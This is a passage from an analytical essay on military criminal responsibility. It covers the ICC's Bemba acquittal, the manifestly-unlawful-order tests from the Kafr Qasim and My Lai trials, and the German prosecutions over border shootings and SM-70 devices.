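A politician can be held to the stricter standard for military commanders. Jean-Pierre Bemba was the president of a political party, but the ICC treated him as a person effectively acting as a military commander. A head of state who personally directs his army would probably also come under Article 28(a).

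Two questions about Article 28 remain open. The first is whether "should have known" demands more of a commander than the Čelebići test. The second is whether the superior's failure must have caused the crimes, because the article covers crimes committed "as a result of" a failure to exercise control properly. A causation requirement makes sense when a superior fails to prevent a crime, but failing to punish a crime afterwards cannot have caused it, although the impunity may lead to later crimes. The appeal judges in Bemba's case put both questions to the parties and then decided the appeal without answering either.

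### Bemba's conviction

Bemba led the *Mouvement de libération du Congo* (MLC), which had its own army and was based in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, put down a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003, and some of them murdered, raped and looted.

In March 2016 three trial judges unanimously convicted Bemba, under Article 28(a), of murder and rape as crimes against humanity, and of murder, rape and pillaging as war crimes. He received eighteen years in prison, according to the ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018). The law professor Leila Sadat notes that the conviction was the court's first under Article 28 and its first for sexual violence.

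Unlike Yamashita, Bemba had working communications. The trial judges found that he was in regular contact with his commander in the field, Colonel Moustapha. He also controlled the MLC's money, could open inquiries and set up courts-martial, and eventually gave the order to withdraw.

Bemba had responded to the allegations, so the difficult question was whether he had done enough. He gave a speech to his troops, opened an inquiry, had some soldiers court-martialled, sent two fact-finding missions, and wrote to the United Nations representative and a human rights federation. The trial judges found these measures limited in mandate, execution or results. They thought Bemba mainly wanted to protect the MLC's public image, and they listed other steps he could have taken, such as moving his troops away from civilians.

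### The remote commander

On 8 June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), the majority first removed many of the crimes from the case. The prosecution had charged murder, rape and pillage by MLC troops across a whole country over several months, which the majority considered too vague to cover individual acts that the prosecution had not properly specified. International Justice Monitor (2018) traces this part of the dispute to the early decision that confirmed the charges in very general terms, which neither side had appealed.

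For the remaining crimes, the majority accepted that Bemba could investigate and punish. It held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to his difficulties as a "remote commander" whose troops were in a foreign country. One witness had testified that an MLC inquiry included Central Africans because they knew the language and could talk to people more easily. The majority took this as evidence that the MLC depended on local help. Bemba also claimed that he wrote to the Central African prime minister to ask for an international inquiry. The prosecution had not contested this at trial, and the majority faulted the trial judges for ignoring it.

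The majority then held that the duty to take "necessary and reasonable measures" does not require a commander to take every conceivable step. He may weigh benefits and drawbacks, consider the effect on his operations, and choose the least disruptive measure if he can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes. Judges have to identify what a diligent commander in his place would have done, given what he knew at the time. They must not draw up a list of things he might have done and convict him for not doing them. A measure can be adequate even if he took it partly to save his troops' reputation, or if an independent inquiry that he set up did poor work.

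The majority also reasoned that whether a commander's measures were adequate depended partly on the number of crimes, since measures too weak to stop five hundred might be enough for twenty. This logic is sound, but it made the acquittal easier because the majority had just removed many of the proven crimes from the case. The majority also considered the evidence of wider crimes by MLC troops mostly very weak, since much of it was media reports and anonymous hearsay.

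Two of the three judges in the majority, Van den Wyngaert and Morrison (2018), went further in *Separate opinion*. They argued that the main duty to control soldiers falls on their immediate commander, because nobody can effectively control thousands of men in person. A general may rely on the officers below him and is at fault only if he fails to monitor them or to replace one who cannot keep order. The judges also insisted that "knew" and "should have known" are different accusations. They compared a commander who should have known to a doctor who sees symptoms but has not yet made a diagnosis. The doctor's fault is that he failed to look further, so it makes no sense to ask which treatment he should have prescribed.

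Their division of labour is realistic, but it makes a general's liability depend on what his subordinate officers tell him, and those officers have the most to lose from an honest report. The two judges admitted that strict standards of proof may free guilty people, and called this "the price that must be paid" for a fair process.

### What the dissenters and critics replied

The two dissenters would have upheld the conviction. Monageng and Hofmański (2018), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*, called the limits on Bemba's power to investigate "entirely speculative". He had created commissions and missions, two of which worked inside the Central African Republic at the height of the fighting. The inquiry with Central African members showed that he could overcome the practical difficulties. Bemba had not specified how those difficulties affected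 any measure he took or attempted.

On the facts, the dissenters are more persuasive. A defence witness said that one of the commissions could not investigate rapes because it had no mandate to enter the country. But two of Bemba's other missions did enter it, so distance alone cannot explain the omission. The majority replied, in effect, that the trial judges had never found that Bemba deliberately limited the mandates. That is a fair criticism of the trial judges' reasoning, but it hardly shows that Bemba did enough.

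The dissenters also objected to how the majority reviewed the evidence. The Appeals Chamber had previously overturned a factual finding only if no reasonable trial court could have made it, but the majority was prepared to intervene whenever it had serious doubts. The trial judges had heard 77 witnesses over almost four years, and the dissenters thought the majority had looked at only a small part of that evidence. They found it striking that the majority neither assessed which measures were necessary and reasonable nor sent the question back to a trial court. As a result, the acquittal gives little guidance on how much a commander in Bemba's position has to do.

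In response, Van den Wyngaert and Morrison traced the trial judges' finding of a widespread attack through several cross-references to one long footnote. Much of the evidence cited there was hearsay, including unsworn statements only a few lines long from people who never appeared in court. They argued that an appeal court that had to accept such findings would be a rubber stamp.

Outside the court, most of the criticism concerned remoteness. An expert writing in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* thought the words "all" and "necessary" call for high expectations of commanders, and that the majority had set the bar "quite low". Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warned that commanders could use distance to avoid their duties, and noted that the trial judges had taken Bemba's location into account. Amnesty's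 *Making sense of command responsibility* defended considering a commander's motives, which can help show whether a measure was reasonable, but also found serious problems in the trial judgment. A comment on the ICC Forum defended the acquittal as fairer to African commanders who face unusual logistical difficulties, and judged that these benefits outweigh any chilling effect.

The majority only required judges to consider what distance prevented a commander from doing, so the fear that distance has become a defence is overstated. A distant commander with a telephone, money and courts-martial can still do a great deal. The more serious risk is that a leader will order a few inquiries, keep well away from them, and then argue that he is not responsible for their poor results. Bemba had spent ten years in detention when he was acquitted, and he became his country's defence minister in 2023.

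### Subordinates, reports and discipline

Each of the three elements depends on something about armies that the judges in these cases had no reason to question.

Effective control matters only if there are subordinates who can commit crimes. A commander's liability is for somebody else's offence, so somebody else must have committed one, normally with the mental element that it requires. If a soldier shells a hospital because of an honest mistake about what the building is, there may be no war crime for his superior to answer for. Nor is a landmine anyone's subordinate, although the person who lays it can be guilty of his own crime. (A later section considers whether an autonomous weapon could count as a subordinate.)

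A commander's knowledge of crimes depends on subordinates who see them, recognise them as crimes, and report them up the chain of command. Yamashita's lawyers argued that the enemy had disrupted this reporting. Bemba heard of the allegations through the media as well as his own organisation, and the judges disagreed about how much he had to believe them to count as knowing of the crimes. Judges Van den Wyngaert and Morrison would not treat a commander as knowing of crimes when he has contradictory reports and cannot tell which is true without investigating, though they accepted that he may then have a duty to investigate.

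The duty to prevent or punish depends on having people who can be disciplined. A commander can warn his troops, retrain them, remove an officer or have an offender arrested. Nearly all the measures Bemba took, and nearly all those the trial judges thought he should have taken, were of this kind. They work because soldiers understand a warning and fear a court-martial, and because punishing one man may deter the others.

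### Ordering a crime and failing to prevent it

Command responsibility covers omissions, such as failing to prevent a crime. A leader who orders a massacre has also failed to prevent it, so in theory a prosecutor could charge him on either basis. Prosecutors normally charge him with ordering it if they can prove that he did. Under Article 25 of the *Rome Statute*, a person is liable if he orders a crime that then occurs or is attempted, and he is a perpetrator if he commits it himself, jointly with others or through another person. Committing a crime through another person is called indirect perpetration, which German courts used in the border cases.

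The distinction matters partly because ordering a crime is usually worse than failing to prevent or punish it. A superior who gives the order wants the crime or knows that it will probably follow, whereas one who fails to act can be liable because he should have known and did not. If there is an order, the prosecution also doesn't have to show which preventive measures were reasonable, and the accused cannot point to his inquiries and letters as a defence. When the evidence before the Yugoslavia tribunal proved both forms of liability for the same crime, the judges convicted the accused of ordering it and treated his rank as a reason for a heavier sentence.

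Prosecutors first brought a graver charge against Bemba, that he had committed the crimes jointly with Patassé. The judges who reviewed the charges in 2009 found too little evidence that he had intended the crimes, and he stood trial as a commander instead.

A commander can face both kinds of liability for a single operation. Suppose a colonel orders his battalion to burn a village, and some of the soldiers also rape women there, which he did not order. He is liable for the burning because he ordered it. To convict him for the rapes, the prosecution has to prove all three elements of command responsibility.

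## Kafr Qasim and My Lai: what makes an order manifestly unlawful

The duty to refuse covers only manifestly unlawful orders, so its scope depends on how courts define that phrase. The best-known definitions come from two trials over the killing of villagers at Kafr Qasim in Israel in 1956 and My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. In both places, some men killed villagers and others under the same command did not, which is some evidence that a soldier in that position could recognize the order as unlawful.

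### The curfew order at Kafr Qasim

In 1956 Kafr Qasim was a village of nearly 2,000 Arab citizens of Israel, a few hundred metres from the Jordanian border. They lived under military government, with a nightly curfew that began at ten o'clock according to Akevot, an Israeli archive institute, or at nine according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases court documents from Kafr Kassem massacre*. On 29 October, the first day of Israel's Sinai campaign against Egypt, the brigade commander, Colonel Issachar Shadmi, brought the curfew forward to five o'clock. The village head heard of the change at about half past four, and most of the villagers working elsewhere that day never heard of it.

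Shadmi gave the order orally to Major Shmuel Malinki, who commanded a Border Police battalion attached to the brigade. According to the IDF's Hebrew account of the case, *דבקות במטרה*, Shadmi wanted the curfew enforced by opening fire, without arrests. Shadmi said he had allowed shooting only if there was a riot or a mass breach of the curfew, but Malinki said the order was to shoot anyone who left his house, and that Shadmi had added that he wanted no sentiments. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Bad apple’ narrative still rotten 57 years after Kafr Qasim Massacre*, Malinki asked what to do with people who broke the curfew, and Shadmi replied with an Arabic blessing for the dead, "may God have mercy on him".

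Malinki then told his officers to shoot to kill anyone found outside after five. When they questioned him, he said to leave the wounded untreated, deal with women and children "without sentiments", and treat villagers coming home from work like everyone else. Informed Comment (2022) reports that Malinki told the court he himself had given the Arabic blessing when asked about people who did not know of the new curfew hour. In trial transcripts released in 2022, a company commander, Chaim Levy, also testified that some casualties had been called desirable. Informed Comment attributes that remark to Malinki, but JFJFP's *Transcripts of Kafr Qasem massacre trial revealed* attributes it to Shadmi.

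Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan, whose platoon held Kafr Qasim, repeated Malinki's orders to his men word for word. Most of the victims died at the western entrance to the village, where a squad commander, Shalom Ofer, stopped them, told them to get down from their vehicles, and established that they were residents on their way home from work. He then ordered his men to fire. Dahan took part in the shooting and reported the number of dead to company headquarters several times.

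Major Kotler, an army officer who was there on other business, tried to stop the killing. When Dahan reported fifteen dead, Kotler demanded that Dahan make sure he had understood his orders. Kotler also appealed to one of the men in charge of the Border Police unit, who replied that he took orders only from his own commander. Malinki ordered a ceasefire after Dahan reported again.

The platoon killed 47 people, including nine women and seventeen children and teenagers. Many accounts give 49 because they include two people who died in the nearby villages of Taybeh and Tira. According to Akevot, the villagers count 51 because they also include an unborn child and an old man whose heart stopped after his grandson's death.

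### The platoons that did not shoot

Most of the officers who received Malinki's order did not carry it out. +972 Magazine reports that Dahan was the only one of eight who did. The Conversation's *Remembering the Palestinians murdered at Kafr Qasim six decades ago* says that two of three units ignored the order, and the prosecutor, in JTA's *Israel Policemen Charged with Disobeying Orders in Killing of 47 Arabs*, also spoke of two other squads. The figures may differ because the sources count units of different sizes. People also died in Taybeh and Tira, but nothing like the killing at Kafr Qasim happened in the other villages.

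The prosecutor used this contrast to argue that Dahan and his men knew the order was illegal. It is good evidence that other men in the same battalion could recognise the order as criminal that evening, though it doesn't prove what Dahan was thinking. The appeal judges later praised the officers and sergeants who had refused the order, calling them the true representatives of the Border Police.

The contrast also weakens the claim that discipline requires obedience to such orders. By the army's own account, the troops enforced the curfew well in most of the villages, with only isolated shooting, so the platoons that held their fire still did the job for which Shadmi wanted them. But their restraint could not help the people of Kafr Qasim. Dahan's platoon had sole control of the village, and even senior officers had to identify themselves to his men before they could enter. (How many people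 have to refuse before an order fails is easier to see in the South Korean case of 2024.)

### The black flag

Eleven men stood trial before a military court, and their main defence was that they had obeyed orders. In October 1958 the court convicted eight of them of murder and acquitted three. According to *Black flag at a crossroads*, a peer-reviewed study of the trial, the case established the doctrine of the manifestly unlawful order in Israeli military law.

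The presiding judge, Benjamin Halevy, wrote that manifest illegality must "wave like a black flag over the given order", in Al-Monitor's (2016) translation. The breach must be certain and apparent from the order itself or from the acts it requires. He excluded illegality that is merely formal, hidden or half hidden, or that only legal experts could find. In the Hebrew text that the IDF reprints, the illegality "pierces the eye and revolts the heart", provided the eye is not blind and the heart is not closed or corrupt. A soldier has no duty to obey such an order and is criminally responsible if he does.

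Shadmi's order contained both kinds of illegality. Halevy found that the new curfew had no legal basis because only the military governor could impose one. No policeman could be expected to know that, and one who stopped villagers on the road and sent them home would have done nothing wrong under the black flag test. But a policeman needed no legal knowledge to see that he must not shoot labourers for breaking a curfew they had never heard of.

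Halevy's test works well for an obviously criminal order and less well for a more doubtful one. He defined an obvious crime by how a decent observer would react to it, and he excluded anyone who did not react that way as blind or corrupt. That is reasonable for holding soldiers to a standard, since a killer should not escape punishment because he felt nothing. But it gives a judge little help when decent people disagree about an order. One speaker in the trial documents, quoted by Middle East Eye, had changed his mind: "At the time, I thought it was reasonable." The appeal judges upheld the test in April 1959 but said that its criteria were not rigid and that each case depended on its circumstances.

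Malinki argued at trial that his order had contained obvious exceptions and that Dahan had failed to understand them. He had told the earlier inquiries, however, that he received a harsh order from Shadmi and carried it out although he opposed it inwardly. The appeal judges held that his men had no discretion to spare people who broke the curfew unknowingly, so the deaths resulted from his order. Malinki had never seen the victims, but his officers had asked him at the briefing about people who would not know of the curfew.

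### The sentences and the ten-pruta fine

Halevy could have imposed life imprisonment. He explained, in a passage quoted in Time's *Israel Day of Atonement*, that he chose lighter sentences mainly because none of the eight had initiated the order. The appeal judges reduced the sentences again. They accepted that the men had believed they were doing their duty, although they also thought that an order so cruel should have troubled the conscience of every last soldier. The chief of staff and the president then made further cuts, which the IDF account lists in years:

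| Convicted man | Trial | Appeal | Chief of staff | President | Left prison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malinki | 17 | 14 | 10 | 7 | Days after Dahan, on medical grounds |
| Dahan | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 | March 1960 |
| Ofer | 15 | 10 | 7 | 4½ | November 1959 |
| Five others | 7 | 3 | | | Before Malinki and Dahan |

Everyone convicted was free about three and a half years after the killings. The appeal judges had also reduced the five lowest-ranking men's convictions from murder to attempted murder because of gaps in the evidence.

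The trial court had severely criticised Shadmi and called his order manifestly illegal, according to JTA's *Military Tribunal Terms Shooting Order in Kfar Kassem Illegal*. A different military court then tried him for the murder of 25 of the victims and for exceeding his authority, and acquitted him of murder in February 1959. The judges found Malinki an unreliable witness and decided that Shadmi had given no instruction about villagers returning from the fields. They reasoned that, whatever he had said about shooting people who broke the curfew, nobody could take it to cover people coming home innocently from an area with no curfew.

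The court convicted Shadmi of exceeding his authority on two counts. It fined him ten prutot, less than half an American cent, for imposing a curfew that only the governor could impose. It reprimanded him for ordering his troops to shoot people merely for breaking the curfew. This second finding is hard to reconcile with so light a penalty. The court did not believe Shadmi's claim that he had limited the shooting to mass breaches, so it accepted that he had told troops to fire on civilians for being outdoors. JTA's *Military Court Acquits Commander in Kafr Kassem Killings* reports that the court nevertheless recommended that he keep his post. Shadmi said afterwards that he felt no guilt.

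All the charges against him concerned orders he had given. The prosecution did not argue that he was guilty because he had failed to control his troops, as the Americans had argued against Yamashita.

### My Lai: two versions of an order

On 15 March 1968, American soldiers of C Company held a memorial service for men killed in the preceding weeks. Their commander, Captain Ernest Medina, then briefed them on an attack planned for the next morning. Intelligence reports incorrectly indicated that a veteran enemy battalion was in the village of My Lai and that the civilians would be gone.

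*United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (United States Court of Military Appeals, 1973) sets out two versions of what Medina ordered. Medina testified that he told the men to burn the huts, kill the livestock, close the wells and destroy the crops, and that he said no when somebody asked about killing women and children. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, testified that Medina told them to kill every living thing. Other witnesses gave some support to each version of the briefing. Calley also said that he reported by radio the next morning that a crowd of detained villagers was delaying him, and that Medina told him to "waste them", which Medina denied.

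Eckhardt (2000), the army's chief prosecutor in these cases, writes in *My Lai* that the only soldiers who claimed to have had orders to kill civilians were those who had killed them. But Medina had given no instructions about civilians who got in the way, which surprised Eckhardt because such instructions were customary.

Calley's platoon met no resistance and found only unarmed people. He left Private Paul Meadlo guarding thirty to forty of them and told him, "You know what to do". When Calley returned, he asked why they were still alive. Meadlo said he had not realised that Calley wanted them killed, and the two men then shot them. At an irrigation ditch, Calley ordered his men to kill a larger group. Meadlo obeyed again, but Private James Dursi refused to fire, and Specialist Robert Maples refused to hand over his machine gun. Calley kept shooting into the ditch with his own rifle from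 about five feet away.

By Eckhardt's count, about 500 people died in the village that morning. He writes that only a small part of the company took part in the killing, but that the others did not protest or complain. Dursi and Maples fulfilled the duty to refuse, which requires only that a soldier not take part in the crime himself. American soldiers had a separate duty to report war crimes, and according to Eckhardt, the men on the ground did not fulfill it.

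### Hugh Thompson

Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, who did most to stop the killing, had not been ordered to kill anyone. He was flying a helicopter over the village with two door gunners, Larry Colburn and Glenn Andreotta, when they realised that the soldiers below were killing civilians. He landed and confronted Calley. A witness quoted in *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) describes the two men screaming at each other face to face, with Calley telling Thompson to mind his own business.

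Thompson then told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or on the villagers he was about to fetch from a bunker. He got the villagers out, and he and his crew took a wounded child to hospital. Their protests to their superiors led higher headquarters to order a ceasefire.

None of the tests in this section would have required Thompson to do this. He had seen the victims, as Dursi had, but he also had his own aircraft, two armed men who trusted him, and a way to reach commanders outside the company.

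### Ordinary sense and understanding

In 1971 a court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people and of assaulting a child of about two with intent to murder. It sentenced him to life in prison, and the reviewing general reduced the sentence to twenty years, as *Calley v. H Callaway* records. President Nixon let him out of the stockade during his appeal, and the army paroled him in 1974.

The trial judge had told the jury that any order to kill unresisting people in the army's custody was illegal. Calley could still be acquitted, because a soldier who follows an illegal order can have a defence. Unless the jury were sure that Calley had no such order, they had to decide whether he knew that it was illegal. If they were sure that he did, he had no defence. If they were not, they could convict him only if they were sure that "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known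 in the same circumstances.

The judge explained, in language close to that of the Einsatzgruppen judges, that a soldier is a reasoning agent who must respond "not as a machine, but as a person". The verdict did not show whether the jury thought Medina had given the order.

Calley's lawyers argued for a more lenient test, under which a soldier should lose his defence only if the order's illegality was plain to a person of "the commonest understanding", a phrase from an American judgment of 1867. Under the stricter standard, they said, a slow-witted soldier could face the death penalty in wartime for disobeying an order and an equally serious punishment for obeying it.

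Calley's lawyers argued that the test should have been whether a person of "the commonest understanding" would have known the order was unlawful, rather than a person of "ordinary sense and understanding". The Court of Military Appeals rejected this argument by two votes to one in December 1973. Judge Quinn agreed that nobody should expect a soldier in combat to make a "refined legal judgment" on a disputed question. But American law had treated the killing of captured enemies as murder for a hundred years, and he wrote that an order to kill infants and unarmed civilians was so plainly illegal that the choice of phrase could not affect the result. Calley had also admitted knowing that soldiers had to treat prisoners with respect and that his unit normally questioned villagers and released those who could account for themselves.

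Judge Duncan agreed with the result but conceded part of the lawyers' point. He thought any objective test risks injustice to the soldier with "the slowest wit and quickest obedience". He wanted to leave any change to the legislature, or to a case in which the wording had harmed the accused.

### The dissent

Chief Judge Darden, in his dissent in *United States v. Calley*, thought the ordinary-understanding test too strict for combat. An army trains its men to obey, and he believed that the defence should above all be fair to the unsophisticated soldier of limited intellect who is doing his best. Under the test, such a man could go to prison for what amounted to carelessness. Darden proposed that a jury should convict only if almost every member of the armed forces would have immediately recognised the order as unlawful, and the accused himself should have recognised it, given his age, rank,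 intelligence, experience and training.

This is a serious argument about fairness, but Calley was a poor example of the man Darden wanted to protect. He was an officer, and Quinn pointed out that a test that considered rank and experience might demand more of him than of an ordinary person. Dursi, a private, understood enough to refuse. A discussion question in the ICRC's *United States, United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* is whether a lieutenant should certainly have refused too.

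Darden's argument about procedure was stronger. He argued that even if Calley would have lost under the better test, a jury should have decided that, and Darden would have granted Calley a new hearing. He also listed circumstances that could have made the alleged order look less criminal at the time. The company had previously taken sniper fire from villagers it left behind, speed mattered, and according to intelligence, everyone in the village was hostile. Although these facts could explain why soldiers feared the villagers, it was still unlawful to shoot them once they were prisoners.

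### The present American rule

The United States kept the stricter standard. Under Rule 916(d) of the 2024 Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets the rules for American military trials, acting under orders is a defence to any offence unless the accused knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known (reprinted in the Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel*, 2025). The highest American military court held that the prosecution must disprove this defence beyond reasonable doubt, and that the judge must explain it to the jury whenever the evidence reasonably raises it (C.A.A.F., 2010).

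The duty to refuse appears separately, in the Defense Department's law of war manual. It covers clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war and orders that troops actually know to be illegal. One example is an order to fire on the shipwrecked, which was the crime in the *Llandovery Castle* case and became important again in the dispute over American boat strikes in 2025. Under the manual, subordinates need not screen orders for doubtful legal points, and their duty is limited when they are not competent to judge whether a rule has been broken.

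### Why the jury acquitted Medina

The army tried Medina separately. Eckhardt first planned to prove that Medina was guilty of murder because he had ordered the killings. Medina's lawyer then asked for a lie detector test. The examiner concluded that Medina was truthful when he denied ordering the deaths of civilians, but untruthful when he denied knowing, between 7:30 and 9:00 that morning, that his men were killing them. After that, the prosecution treated him as a commander who had known of the crimes, had been able to stop at least some of them, and had done nothing.

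The jury was not allowed to see the test results, but it was allowed to hear what Medina had told the examiner before the test: that at 10.25 he had ordered his platoon leaders to stop killing innocent civilians. By then most of the victims were dead. Medina had stayed outside the village, and no witness placed him at any of the group killings. But his interpreter had begged him to stop the killing, he had working radios, and when he found bodies on a trail he ordered a ceasefire, which his men obeyed.

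Eckhardt relied on Yamashita's case as a precedent, according to an August 1971 newspaper report on Famous Trials (1971), but he adopted a much narrower standard than the one under which Yamashita was hanged. The prosecution's brief, also on Famous Trials, quoted the army's general rule that a commander is responsible if he knows or should know of war crimes by his troops. Yet it argued for criminal liability only if a commander knowingly takes part or knowingly fails to intervene. The judge, in a summary reproduced by Digital History, similarly told the jury that the prosecution contended Medina had a duty to interfere "after actual awareness". The jury acquitted Medina on all charges in September 1971.

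The narrower standard probably followed from the charge. Eckhardt explains that My Lai was technically not a war crime, so prosecutors had to use the ordinary offences in American military law, and murder requires more than neglect. The standards were still uneven, because a jury could convict Calley for failing to recognise what an ordinary person would have, while Medina's jury had to be sure of what he actually knew. Under the Čelebići test, the interpreter's pleas would have been enough to put Medina on notice.

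Prosecutors charged sixteen men over My Lai and tried five, and only Calley was convicted. About fifteen other suspects could not be court-martialed because they had already left the army. Witnesses also claimed to remember less as public sympathy for Calley grew.

### The tests compared

| Test | Who must be able to see that the order is unlawful | How it treats a soldier of low understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
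| Black flag | Anyone whose eye is not blind and whose heart is not closed or corrupt | No special allowance in the definition |
| Ordinary sense and understanding | An ordinary person in the same circumstances, or the accused himself if he actually knew | No allowance |
| Darden's proposal | Almost every member of the armed forces, and the accused in view of his own abilities | He keeps the defence if he could not have been expected to recognise the illegality |

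The shootings at Kafr Qasim and My Lai were manifestly unlawful under all three tests, so the tests' exact wording matters mostly in harder cases. A soldier's actual knowledge also matters in those cases. An American private who is a lawyer loses his defence if he knows that an order is unlawful, even if nobody else in his platoon could tell. Halevy's definition does not cover him because it depends on what is visible on the order itself.

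In practice, all three tests depend on somebody being at the scene. Ofer had the villagers standing in front of him and had established that they were coming home from work. Calley could see infants in the ditch. The artillery crews who shelled My Lai before the landing could not see the villagers. If they had heard the same intelligence as the infantry, they believed they were firing at an enemy battalion in a village without civilians, and they had no duty to refuse under any of the tests. Malinki was an exception because he had learned from his officers' questions who the victims would be.

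### How wide the duty should be

One criticism of the rule is that it covers little except atrocities. A government can do great harm with orders that are unlawful for reasons a soldier cannot see, or that break a disputed rule. In *The Discipline of Refusal*, Kurt Shulkitas (2026) adds orders that are each lawful but together damage a country's constitution. He argues that military doctrine requires officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but gives them no comparable rule for orders of this kind.

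The traditional objection to a wider duty is that it would make every soldier a judge. The American court that coined the "commonest understanding" test in 1867 warned that without such a limit "the camp would be turned into a debating school" and the moment for action would be lost in argument. Shulkitas also sees a political danger. He calls a force quick to refuse "a catastrophe waiting for an opportunity", and argues that officers who refuse every lawful policy they think harmful to the constitution put their own judgment above that of the elected government.

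This reply is convincing against a duty that would punish soldiers for obeying any order that later proved unlawful, because a private could then go to prison for wrongly obeying or wrongly refusing. It is weaker against a right to refuse. American law punishes disobedience only if the order was lawful, so a soldier who refuses an order that a court later finds unlawful has committed no offence, even if its illegality was not obvious. But he bears the risk of being wrong, and disobeying a superior officer's lawful command in wartime can carry the death penalty. Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* reported that a soldier who refused an order had to prove it illegal at his court-martial and rarely succeeded.

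The fear that an army will become a debating school also has less force against a duty to ask questions. Neither massacre took place under enemy fire, and at Kafr Qasim the officers had time to question Malinki before the curfew began. Their questions established that his order to shoot anyone out of doors included villagers coming home from work, and did not disrupt the operation. Several of the officers then declined to carry out the order. Meadlo's case is less encouraging, because he learned what Calley meant and obeyed.

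Shulkitas proposes something similar for the doubtful cases. An officer with a credible constitutional concern would put it in writing to his commander and send a copy to an inspector general, but the commander would still decide. A written objection would have been useless at Kafr Qasim, where the killing took about an hour. It works better against a policy that lasts for months, when people with more information and legal advice can still change it.

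The narrow duty therefore seems right for punishing subordinates, especially junior ones. But it leaves responsibility for less obvious crimes with the superiors who plan and supervise operations, so it is fair to the victims only if courts hold those superiors to account. In these two cases, a court reprimanded Shadmi and fined him ten prutot, and a jury acquitted Medina.

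## The inner German border: guards, automatic guns and the leaders who ordered both

After the massacres at Kafr Qasim and My Lai, courts punished men at the scene and did little to their superiors. By contrast, after Germany reunited in 1990, its courts mostly gave suspended sentences to guards who had shot fugitives on the East German border, but sent several of the leaders behind their orders to prison. The cases also raised a new problem, because some fugitives had died without anyone shooting at them. East Germany (the German Democratic Republic, or GDR) had fitted its border fences with automatic guns that fired when somebody touched a wire.

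About two and a half million people left the GDR for the West between 1949 and 1961. On 13 August 1961 the government sealed the border, with what became the Berlin Wall in the city and with fences and minefields elsewhere. Until 1989 ordinary citizens below retirement age had almost no legal way out. Federal German prosecutors put the number of deaths at the border at 264, and a private association put it at 938, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001). The GDR kept such incidents secret, so nobody has an exact figure. Even for the Berlin Wall alone, Hertle and Nooke's *Die Todesopfer an der Berliner Mauer 1961-1989* (2011) reports one official count of 78 deaths and another of 122.

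### The SM-70

The SM-70 was a metal funnel packed with explosive and steel fragments. Border troops fixed them to the fence at several heights and stretched trip wires alongside, which set off the charge when pulled or cut. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of East German secret police files, a single factory near Dessau made the devices, they fired towards GDR territory, and there were none at the Berlin Wall. In Berlin the GDR relied on guards with rifles.

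Germany's highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), later examined how the GDR's leaders had adopted the device. According to BGH (1994), the heads of the defence ministry discussed a paper in December 1971 on fitting more of the border with SM-70s. The paper stated that the fragments had enough energy to disable anyone who tried to get through, and reported that 75 per cent of the wild animals hit in trials had suffered fatal wounds. Heinz Kessler, then chief of the army's main staff, asked whether the funnel could hold hard rubber balls instead. Erich Honecker, the party leader, decided against it.

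Honecker chaired the National Defence Council, a body of about fourteen party and army leaders that set border policy. The council approved the plan in July 1972 and voted for more devices in 1974, 1976 and 1977. By then, a report had described the SM-70 as the most effective barrier on the border.

The GDR already had landmines, but they did not always stop people. In April 1971, eighteen-year-old Klaus Seifert lost a foot to one but still reached West Germany, where he died a few weeks later. Hans-Friedrich Franck also got across after setting off an SM-70 in January 1973, and died in hospital the next day. Wolfgang Vogler set off three SM-70s in July 1974. Guards left him for twenty minutes, dragged him by the legs to a lorry, and left him in it for about another twenty. He reached a hospital almost two hours after the explosion and died the following day. The indictment in the 1994 case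 covered seven deaths: four from SM-70s, one from a landmine and two from guards' rifles. This count does not show how many people the devices killed in all.

The GDR denied that the devices existed. In March 1976 Michael Gartenschläger, a former East German prisoner living in the West, dismantled one and took it away to prove otherwise, as Stasi-Mediathek describes. A secret police squad shot him dead a month later when he went back for another.

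In October 1983 Honecker announced that the GDR would remove all of its roughly 60,000 devices. *5 October*, an entry in the online history Chronik der Mauer, attributes the decision to a United Nations convention restricting indiscriminate weapons. The National Defence Council had discussed other reasons that July. The defence minister complained that the devices stood only 30 to 50 metres from the frontier, where West Germans could attack them, fugitives who had set one off could still get across, and people on the other side could watch and document the recovery of the dead. He wanted to move the devices further inland. Honecker spoke of avoiding political damage and preferred to have no mines at all. The convention may well have added to the embarrassment, but neither man objected to killing fugitives in the remarks quoted in the judgment.

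The troops had removed the SM-70s by the end of 1984 and the landmines by July 1985. Frank Mater, aged twenty, set off an SM-70 in March 1984, five months after the announcement, and died at the scene.

### The guards and their orders

At 3:15 a.m. on 1 December 1984, Michael-Horst Schmidt leaned a ladder against the Berlin Wall. A guard called W. shouted to him to stop and fired warning shots. Then W. and a second guard, H., fired at him with their rifles set to continuous fire. They fired 52 rounds, and one of W.'s hit Schmidt in the back as he put a hand on top of the Wall. Prompt medical help would have saved him, but he reached hospital only about two hours later because of secrecy rules that the guards did not know about. Their superiors praised them and complained only about the amount of ammunition they had used.

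The Bundesgerichtshof's *The shootings at the Berlin wall case* (1992) sets out the escalating orders given to W. and H. A guard was to call to the fugitive, try to reach him on foot, fire a warning shot, and then aim single shots at his legs. If none of this worked, he was to keep shooting, to kill if necessary, so killing the fugitive was preferred to letting him escape.

The main legal difficulty was that the GDR had treated these shootings as lawful, and a German court may not convict someone for an act that was lawful at the time. Homicide was a crime in the GDR too, but the State Borders Act allowed guards to fire to prevent a serious crime, and the authorities usually classed an escape over the Wall as one. The trial judges dealt with this by reading the Act strictly. It required guards to spare life where possible, so in their view it permitted single shots but not bursts of continuous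 fire.

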